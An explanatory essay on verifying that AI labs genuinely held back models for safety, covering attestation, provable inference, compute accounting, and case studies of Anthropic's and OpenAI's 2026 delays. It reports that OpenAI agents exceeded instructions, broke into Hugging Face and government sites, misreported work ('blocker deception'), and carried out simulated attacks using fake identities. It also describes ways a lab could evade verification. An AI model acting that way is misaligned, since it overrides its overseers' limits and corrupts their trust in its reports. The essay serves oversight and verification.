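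A lab could easily hide the computing power for such a project. The agents wrote 6 billion tokens, or about 6,300 a second. If the model had a trillion parameters, writing them would take roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. About 130 H100s could do this even at a tenth of their peak speed. The agents also had to read a lot of text, which takes more chips, but even 1,300 would be less than 1% of a 200,000-chip fleet.

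### Remote attestation

A lab can have its servers produce evidence of what they are running. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report that identifies the software on its machine, and someone elsewhere checks the report. This takes four steps:

1. *Measured start-up.* As the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, in a place where later software can add to them but can't erase them.
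2. *A key in the chip.* The chip holds a secret signing key and never releases it. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures.
3. *A signed report.* The checker sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and that number, so the server can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. *Comparison.* The checker verifies the signature and looks for the measurements in a published list of approved software.

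Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's security guide, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a processor called the Secure Enclave verifies each server's software during start-up and attests to it. Apple promised to publish every production version of the software, along with a log of measurements. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's description of the log as "append-only", which means Apple can add entries but can't change or remove old ones.

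The user's own device checks the server's software. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running "publicly listed software". Researchers can download that software and look for anything that would break Apple's privacy promises.

A report of what a server loaded at start-up proves little if an engineer can log in later and load something else. Apple's design rules in *Private Cloud Compute* therefore forbid any access that would let its staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. They also forbid any way of adding such access while a server is running.

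A lab that wanted to use attestation to show that it held back a model would need its server to hash the weights it loads and include the hash in its report. A measurement of the server's program alone doesn't distinguish one model from another, because the program is the same whichever weights file it loads.

The list of machines would also have to be longer. Apple has extended its system to Google's data centres, and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. Someone who sends a question from a phone needs to know only that the server answering it is on the ledger. But a rival who suspects a lab of secretly using a model is worried about the machines that are not on the ledger.

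### When the lab owns the machines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors that produce attestation reports. The attacker needs physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can extract secret keys, including some that sign these reports, and can then run AI work without the protections the reports are meant to guarantee, even on Nvidia's AI chips.

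Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier (2025) replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to withstand.

Schneier's objection is especially strong when a lab attests to its own conduct. While a bank that rents servers mostly has to worry about a dishonest technician, a rival checking on a lab has to worry about the lab itself, which keeps the machines in its own building and can take as long as it likes to tamper with them. If the lab extracted one key, it might be able to sign clean reports for a server that is running the withheld model.

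Reports from a lab's own machines are therefore only as trustworthy as the physical security around them, and someone other than the lab has to provide that security. The lab could put the attested servers in a cloud company's building, or let inspectors install cameras and seals. It could also copy a precaution Apple takes with Google's hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation that rests on at least two chips or other trusted starting points from independent vendors, so one stolen key isn't enough to forge the attestation.

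### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because the checker doesn't have to trust the machine that produced it. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that can prove which model gave an answer. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation as stated but reveals nothing else about the secret inputs, here the model's weights. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs of inference (running a finished model) could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

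The process has four stages:

1. *Commit.* The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the weights.
2. *Answer.* The model replies to a request as usual, and the provider keeps the prompt and the reply.
3. *Prove.* Separate hardware repeats the computation afterwards, records each step, and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that output.
4. *Check.* Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check it on an ordinary processor.

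An older, simpler test shows how checking a computation can take less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each a 1,000 by 1,000 table of numbers. Repeating the calculation the usual way takes a billion multiplications, but the checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr with about three million. If C is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time, so twenty rounds, each with a new random column, have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. FlashProve applies a far more elaborate form of random checking to an encoded record of the whole computation.

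Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 17 billion). In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called a router picks one of 128 blocks of weights, and one other block is always active. FlashProve does work only for the active blocks. It also proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing which block it chose.

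Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, report these results:

| Measure | Result for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
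| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 70 to 95 times as much |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

The proving speed of 110 tokens a second is less impressive than it sounds because it includes all the tokens in the prompt. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains from the technical report that each proof in the main test confirmed only one output token, the first after the prompt. Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 223 seconds, so the system confirmed one new token roughly every nine seconds. When the researchers tried checking every token of a reply, it took no measurable extra time, and the system confirmed about 39 reply tokens a second.

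The only earlier proof of the same model, from a system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, filled 93.6 GB, and took another 17.7 hours to check. 孙 points out that the two tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, but the improvement is still very large.

FlashProve can't yet prove a commercial chatbot's answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists the main restrictions. The system works on a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, limits the prompt and reply to 1,024 tokens combined, and covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually add some randomness, and their users often paste in documents many times longer than the token limit.

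The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic used the proof language Lean to verify the protocol's main security guarantees, but it describes the work as "intermediate progress" and doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Other groups are trying to overcome the same limits. In August 2026, the company Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results and that the system also relies on whole-number arithmetic. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how quickly the cost of such proofs has fallen in the last two years. Real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

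For now, no lab could practically prove every request. Proving a request takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of serving it, so a lab with 200,000 chips could serve customers on only about 2,100 to 2,800 of them while the rest made proofs. Proving a random 0.1% of requests would add about 7% to 10% to the GPU time needed for serving, which a lab might accept.

### Re-running a sample

A checker who can use the weights can instead run the model again, which takes less compute. The lab logs every prompt and reply, and the checker later picks some at random and sees whether the model gives the same replies. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing reply at once instead of producing them one by one.

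The formula for chip inspections also gives the number of replies to sample. If a different model wrote 0.1% of the logged replies, the checker would need to sample 2,995 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one that the different model wrote. FlashProve could prove 2,995 replies in under eight hours on one H100 if the model was no larger than Maverick and the requests were as short as in the test.

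Re-running a model is less precise than a proof. As with re-run training, the checker has to accept near matches, and one tiny difference can change which token the model picks and then every token after it. A lab might therefore pass off a slightly altered model as the original. Engineers can make a model give exactly the same output each time, but this may slow it down and make the software harder to update. If monitored machines become too slow, a lab will want to do its serious work on unmonitored ones.

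The checker also needs to run the weights somewhere that neither side can tamper with. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols for verifying inference that need only a few extra tokens of computation. They build on methods that hide a customer's request from the provider, which makes it hard for the provider to process only the test part honestly. But in internal deployment the lab is both the customer and the provider, so the request can't be hidden from the provider.

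### Accounting for every machine

Attestation, cryptographic proofs and re-running can all show that a given output came from a given model, but not that another model produced nothing. For example, a lab could prove that model A generated ten million replies on Monday even if it was also running model B in another building.

As 孙 notes, a stack of FlashProve proofs would show only that the inference took place, and the company could have been training other models at the same time. Regulators therefore could not use the proofs alone to confirm that certain chips are doing only inference and no training, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as an example of a claim worth proving. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic has a similar use in mind.

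To support a claim that it didn't use model B, a lab has to make many positive claims about what its machines were doing instead. A checker who knows about every machine and can establish what each one was doing in every hour can rule out that model B ran. This requires a full list of machines, a count of the work they did, and logs that nobody can edit unnoticed.

The lab must again prove that its list of chips is complete, which is harder here than for training because 130 chips are easier to hide than 100,000.

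A checker could test how busy a lab's chips are. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) argues that existing protections such as Nvidia's confidential computing reveal too little about what a well-funded adversary is doing with its chips. The paper tests whether puzzles that load a chip's processors or memory can reveal how heavily the chip is being used. If a supposedly idle chip solves a puzzle more slowly than it should, it is probably also doing other work.

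A memory test would be particularly useful for detecting secret use. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up a terabyte, which requires at least 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. A checker could fill a machine's spare memory with random data and repeatedly request pieces of it. If the machine always returned them promptly and correctly, it would have no room left for model B.

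*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that combines several of these checks. It would identify every forward pass (one run of a model over its input) and trace when and on what hardware it ran. Checkers would repeat computations on several kinds of trusted machine, account for the chips' resources and wipe their memory. Air gaps and physical monitoring would stop data from leaving by another route. The system could enforce a rule that only approved models may run.

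A list of approved models works much better than a ban on model B. An engineer could give B a new fingerprint by changing a single weight, and a search of the logs for the old fingerprint would find nothing. But the altered copy still wouldn't match any model on the approved list.

None of this is ready for a large data centre. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers the related case of a lab that secretly trains models on chips it has declared for inference. The paper concludes that without reliable tests of work and memory, frequent memory wipes and very accurate re-running, inspections would hardly slow the training. It finds none of the three obviously feasible at short notice.

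Logs are the most mature part of such a proof. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among the available methods. A common design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. In a log with a billion entries, the lab can prove that a given entry is present by supplying about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

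The lab would send the final hash to several outsiders every hour, so it couldn't rewrite last week's entries or show different versions to different people. But it could still leave something out when it first wrote the log. To make omissions easier to notice, each machine can write a numbered entry every minute, even when idle, and the lab would have to explain any missing number. This wouldn't expose a machine that had never been connected to the log, because its absence would leave no gap in the numbering.

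### Fourteen days without model B

Suppose a lab finishes model B and later claims that nobody used it for research in its first 14 days. The lab owns 200,000 chips, and its older model A served customers and wrote code for staff throughout those days. Four kinds of record would support the claim.

| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-access log | Who opened or copied B's weights, and when | Copies made before the log began, such as checkpoints left on the training cluster |
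| Job scheduler records | Which jobs ran on which chips, and which model each job was supposed to use | A job that names A but loads B, or a machine that the scheduler doesn't control |
| Attested serving | That the listed machines loaded A's weights | Unlisted machines, and listed ones that someone has physically tampered with |
| Chip-hours reconciled with declared jobs | How much computing power was left over for B | Any use small enough to fit within the error |

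These records are more convincing together, because a lie in one can show up in another. If a job is listed as using model A but loads model B, the scheduler records look normal, but the weight-access log should show that someone opened B. If that log is incomplete, the checker might still catch the job by re-running a sample of it and comparing the outputs.

Reconciling chip-hours is weak evidence on its own. In 14 days, 200,000 chips supply 67.2 million chip-hours. Even if the declared jobs account for 99% of them, which would be very good bookkeeping, 672,000 are unaccounted for. The Fermat project would have needed about 34,000 (130 chips for 11 days), so the unaccounted hours could cover nearly 20 projects of that size.

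The checker should therefore look at how the missing hours are distributed. If they are gaps of a few minutes while chips switch between jobs, B would have been very awkward to run, because someone would have had to move a terabyte of weights in and out each time. If 16 neighbouring chips have no declared work for nine days, the lab needs to explain why.

The lab could make its claim easier to check by encrypting B's weights as soon as training ends, giving part of the key to an outside evaluator and wiping the training cluster. The checker could then concentrate on the few machines that receive the key, instead of all 200,000 chips. But the evaluator would have to watch the encryption and the wiping, since the lab could use a copy made earlier without the key.

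Some of the technology for this is in development. Anthropic has described a design called Confidential Inference, in which a secure loader handles the decrypted weights. The company suggested that the loader might eventually require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model. A lab could make the loader require the evaluator's signature too, so that every use of B would leave a record outside the lab.

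Anthropic also suggested limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At a combined limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 116 days. The limit wouldn't prevent research, because the agents in the Fermat project wrote only 25 kilobytes a second, at about four bytes a token.

Staff would still need to test B for dangers during the 14 days, and some of those tests are hard to separate from research. To find out whether B could automate AI research, testers have to give it AI research to do, and it might find a better training method. The lab could use problems it has already solved and lock up B's answers until the wait is over. That would keep the answers out of the next model's code, but a tester who saw a good idea could still remember it.

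## Showing that caution was the reason for the delay

Even complete records of those 14 days wouldn't show why the lab withheld model B. A lab that is short of chips, unhappy with its product or waiting for a better time to launch can leave much the same logs as a cautious one. To establish the reason, outsiders need to know what people at the lab expected, what they wrote down and what they gave up by waiting.

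### The date without caution

The hard part of measuring a counterfactual delay is finding when the lab would have acted without the extra caution, because several things usually hold up a project at once. A lab can't begin pretraining until its chips, data, code and safeguards are all ready, so whichever comes last sets the start date. An outsider should therefore take the extra safeguards off the list and find when the last of the remaining items was ready.

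Suppose a lab planned to begin a run on 9 November and actually began on 5 January, the day its new security measures were ready. Its data was ready on 20 November, but the last of its chips didn't arrive until 10 December. The lab can truthfully say that it started 57 days late and spent those days improving security. But it would have had to wait for the chips until 10 December anyway, so the security work delayed the run by only 26 days.

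Runs also start late for reasons other than a shortage. If the lab's last few runs each began about three weeks after the planned date, this one would probably have begun around 30 November anyway. A fair estimate of the delay is then 36 days instead of 57.

Evidence of when the run was originally due to start has to predate the decision to wait, because after that decision everyone at the lab knows which date would look best. A manager who tries to recall the planned date in December may pick the most ambitious of several schedules, perhaps sincerely. A purchase order written in September can't have been intended to support an announcement the company decided on in November. The best documents are those an outsider also has a copy of, such as a contract reserving a cloud provider's chips from a certain date, because the lab can't quietly replace them.

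The months before GPT-4's release show how hard it is to work out afterwards how much of a delay was due to caution. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) dates the end of training to August 2022, and the company released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI named worry about an AI race as one reason for the wait, and outside experts spent part of that time looking for dangers in the model. But OpenAI's staff also used those months to train the model to follow instructions, build a service around it and launch ChatGPT with an older model. Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February. Caution added three months if the ordinary work would have taken four, and none if it would have taken all seven. No public schedule from August 2022 shows how long that work would have taken.

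### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei gave Anthropic's delay one paragraph in the essay that announced the 14-day wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted it on LessWrong. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He said it moved pretraining to January primarily to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. He added that Anthropic was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run again if it needed to.

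Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

He announced other measures at the same time, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

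The staff moves are the easiest part to confirm, because more than a hundred people can't change jobs without former colleagues, recruiters and rival labs hearing about it. An auditor could inspect the restricted clusters and the list of security fixes. If pretraining starts in January, the companies that supply Anthropic's chips should be able to see it.

The November date is much harder to check, and the whole claim depends on it. Someone would have to find it in a calendar, a budget or a chip contract from before the decision. By 5 December, five days after the essay appeared, no outsider had publicly confirmed it. Another claim that something didn't happen is that no incident caused the delay. California's officials should know whether Anthropic has reported a critical safety incident to them, but they can't rule out incidents that it didn't report or notice.

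Within hours, readers of StanislavKrym's post were debating whether caution was the reason for the delay. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training "as part of a natural cycle". Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, somebody would blow the whistle. A third was suspicious because the delay ends close to the day the new Congress convenes.

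The natural-cycle explanation is the most serious of these doubts, and it could be true even if no one lied. Anthropic could have sincerely raised its standards when reinforcement learning would have kept its chips busy until January anyway. Caution would then be a real motive, but it would have caused almost no delay.

A political motive for the delay would also be compatible with sincere caution. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants Congress to make law, so the delay helps his case for legislation. But someone who thought the race was dangerous would want both the delay and the law.

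Amodei also cites Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its choice in ways that are not obvious. If so, the record is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about this delay.

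### OpenAI's halted release

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 followed two months of trouble. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. By then it had restarted some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

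He was right about the first part. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. It also paused training of its most advanced models again.

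On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not go ahead with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had been aiming to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

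Journalists described OpenAI's restraint differently. Beaumont called it a delay, Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Zeff's description has proved the most accurate. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared it with GPT-6 Astra as the previous Astra release. His price comparison also includes GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation as the withheld model, so OpenAI withheld only the stronger of the two.

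Customers therefore got a new top model 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. The delay caused by scrapping Astra 6.1 is harder to estimate, because OpenAI might have launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November anyway. In that case, customers lost only a few weeks' use of an intermediate version. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it kept the benefit of the pretraining.

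#### What the experts said

The outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but were uneasy about who had made it. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release over failed safety tests. He wanted independent oversight and a way to learn how OpenAI had reached its decision. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two problems, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the fault in place.

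Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell such a car. But he pointed out that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called the decision only one small step and argued that enforceable regulation matters more than slowing down. Jackson also gave OpenAI credit, but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone.

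#### Other explanations

A shortage of chips is one possible reason for the decision. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips might prefer to skip an expensive model and wait for a cheaper one, and GPT-6.2 Astra did go on sale at 80% of GPT-6 Astra's price. But a lab whose only problem is a chip shortage can release a model to fewer people or charge more for it, without publicly saying that the model deceives its users.

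A company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. But Jackson notes that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had by then been selling Astra for more than two weeks, which is some evidence that flaws of this general kind don't make a model unsellable.

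In August, some of 刘's sources raised the possibility that labs would learn to blame safety whenever a training run went badly, and pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell a delay for safety from a failed run. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit that pattern very well, because Zeff reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. However, that judgement also comes from OpenAI.

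The successor is a partial test of whether OpenAI meant what it said. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on scope. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this fault "blocker deception" and has a section on it. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

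OpenAI had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra partly for dishonest reporting. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in some ways worse at reporting than the model already on sale, but may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. To find out whether the company used the same standard in November as in September, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests.

### Delays that a government imposed

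A government order can interrupt service just as caution can, but it is easier to identify as the cause. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 and restored them on 1 July, after officials had lifted the order (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic was willing to sell both models before and after those 19 days, so its own caution explains little or none of the gap.

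Even here, the lab made part of the decision. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which ones were American. A company that wanted credit for restraint could point to the broader suspension. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know whether the company had a practical alternative.

The reason for the delay is less clear for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company initially limited at the government's request. OpenAI could formally have refused, but Lawfare's analysis calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, so refusing might have harmed the company. The request changed nothing if OpenAI had already planned a limited release, but if it had planned a full one, the government caused the delay, even if OpenAI's announcement sounded cautious. OpenAI's release plan from the week before the request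 would show which kind of release it had planned.

### Tests of motive

Planning documents show when the lab would have released the capability had it not been cautious, but they may not record why the date changed. Board minutes taken at the time are better evidence of the reason. If directors heard about a late chip delivery and a security gap at the same meeting, the minutes should record both. Outsiders rarely see such records, but Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes, and it now has public shareholders who could try.

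The lab's use of its chips during the delay is harder to misrepresent. Leaving 200,000 chips idle for 42 days would waste about 202 million chip-hours, or roughly $400 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Few companies would do that just to look cautious. A lab is much more likely to give the chips other work. Moving them to testing and monitoring would support the claim of caution, but if they go to reinforcement learning on the current model, the lab may have given up very little.

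OpenAI's August pause does fairly well on this test. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety, and 杨 specifies in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that these included many researchers and a lot of computing power. 刘 gives OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A company that only wanted an excuse for a late model wouldn't have had to commit these resources.

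Staff testimony is valuable because many people know when a large run was supposed to start. The absence of leaks also becomes stronger evidence over time. Five days without a leak about Anthropic's delay is almost no evidence, but if half of all false claims of this sort were exposed within a year, a year without a leak would double the odds that a claim was true, taking an outsider from 50% confidence to 67%.

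A lab's earlier rules help show that caution caused a delay if they would have required the same decision before anyone knew it would be convenient. OpenAI's framework had called since April 2025 for safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, so its rules already required the caution it showed over Astra in August. Anthropic based its delay on a higher standard that it adopted at the same time, so the delay can't be compared with an older rule.

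| Test | Anthropic's postponed training run | OpenAI's halted release |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plans | Amodei gives November as the original month, with no older public document to support it | The company gave October as the planned month; partners may hold older evidence of it |
| Board minutes | Not public, but shareholders could ask to see them | Not public |
| Computing power | Unknown; the chips may be busy with later stages of training | In August, some moved to alignment and monitoring; unknown after the September halt |
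| Revenue forgone | None yet, because the model wouldn't have been ready for months | Probably some, over 17 to 47 days |
| Staff testimony | Moves of more than 100 people are easy to confirm; the November date is not | A named safety chief described two specific faults |
| Earlier rules | The standard was new | The August pause fits the 2025 framework; the bar for the September tests is unclear |

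OpenAI's case is the stronger of the two because the company was weeks from launch, so it clearly had something to hold back, and because the faults it described were embarrassing. Anthropic's staff moves are better evidence of caution than its six-week delay, because they are expensive and outsiders will notice if they don't happen.

### Cost as evidence

A delay is convincing evidence of caution only if a lab without that caution would have refused to accept the resulting losses, so it matters how large the losses from these delays were and who bore them.

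The decision probably hurt OpenAI immediately. The company dropped the launch the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson saw users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI was also under pressure to grow. 刘 cites reports that its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion and some investors complained that it was falling behind Anthropic. Jackson says investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less likely that OpenAI announced the decision to please them.

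Anthropic has yet to bear the cost of the delay, which depends on how good its next model turns out to be. The company told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to 刘. At that rate it takes in about $7.5 billion in six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, launching it six weeks later would cost about $750 million. This estimate assumes that the launch slips by the full six weeks, but Anthropic may make up some of that time in later training.

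Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared. If investors reward such announcements, even a lab that isn't cautious has a reason to make them.

One morning's trading can't establish that, however. The shares had been listed less than two weeks earlier and had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. An 8% rise to $98.85 implies a previous price of about $91.50, so they had already gained more than 10% from that low before anyone read the essay. The essay also proposed legislation and several other measures, any of which could have moved the price. An investor might reasonably have disliked the delay but liked the news that Anthropic was less likely to have an accident like OpenAI's. To isolate the effect, an analyst would at least have to subtract the movement of other AI shares that day.

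### What securities law adds

Anthropic's listing gives outsiders a further reason to believe its factual statements. The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. Shareholders who sue must show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case without proving that anyone lost money.

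If Anthropic invented the delay and this contributed to the 8% rise in its share price, people who bought that morning could claim damages when the truth came out and the shares fell. A larger rise would increase the amount a false announcement could cost Anthropic.

Amodei published the essay on a personal website, but that makes little difference. In 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over a Twitter post saying he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. Shareholders also sued, but a jury found Musk not liable in 2023, even though the judge had ruled that the statement was untrue.

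The law supports some parts of Anthropic's claim better than others. "We moved pretraining from November to January" is a statement about dates, which internal records would confirm or contradict. The rule also covers half-truths, so Anthropic could violate it by giving only safety as the reason if it knew that its chips wouldn't be ready until January. The January start is a forecast, and US law largely protects a listed company's forecasts if the company makes them in good faith or attaches proper warnings.

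The stated motive gets the least support. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about what directors had told shareholders before a merger, the US Supreme Court held that a company's stated reasons can count as facts. But it also held that a hidden motive is not enough for liability unless the statement also misleads people about its subject matter. If Anthropic did delay the run and improve its security in the meantime, a shareholder would struggle to win a case by arguing that the executives privately cared more about Congress. The word "primarily" makes such a case even harder to win, because it implies that there were other reasons.

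All of this deters lying only if someone is likely to find out. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so an employee who knew there had never been a November plan could profit from reporting the lie. The rule against misleading investors also covers sales of private shares, so it applied to OpenAI in September too. But a private company has fewer shareholders who might sue, and no daily share price that could be used to measure the effect of a false statement.

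Anthropic could take on more of this risk by putting the original start date, the new one and the reasons for the change in its first annual report. Its chief executive and chief financial officer would have to certify the report personally, and they could face criminal charges for knowingly certifying a false one.

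## Having outsiders check the claim

Outside accountants also have to audit a listed company's annual report. They read records that shareholders never see, then sign an opinion on the accounts. An outside checker could do the same for an AI lab's claim that it held back a capability. The checker could read the September schedule, the chip contracts and the board minutes, and tell the public whether they support the claim, without revealing what else is in them.

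When an outside checker reviews the claim, the public has to trust the checker instead of the lab. That helps only if the checker is independent of the lab, sees the records that matter, understands them, and can publish unwelcome findings. Suppose again that an outsider is 30% confident that a lab is restrained, and that 90% of restrained labs and 10% of unrestrained ones would pass an honest check. A pass raises the outsider's confidence to 79%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the checker would approve the lab regardless of the evidence, 28% of unrestrained labs would pass, and a pass would raise confidence to only about 58%.

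### Amodei's plan and the first agreements

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where such cooperation is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and said Anthropic would take it without waiting for anyone else. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

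Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff get employee-like access, and Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Evaluators other than METR get less access and less freedom to publish.

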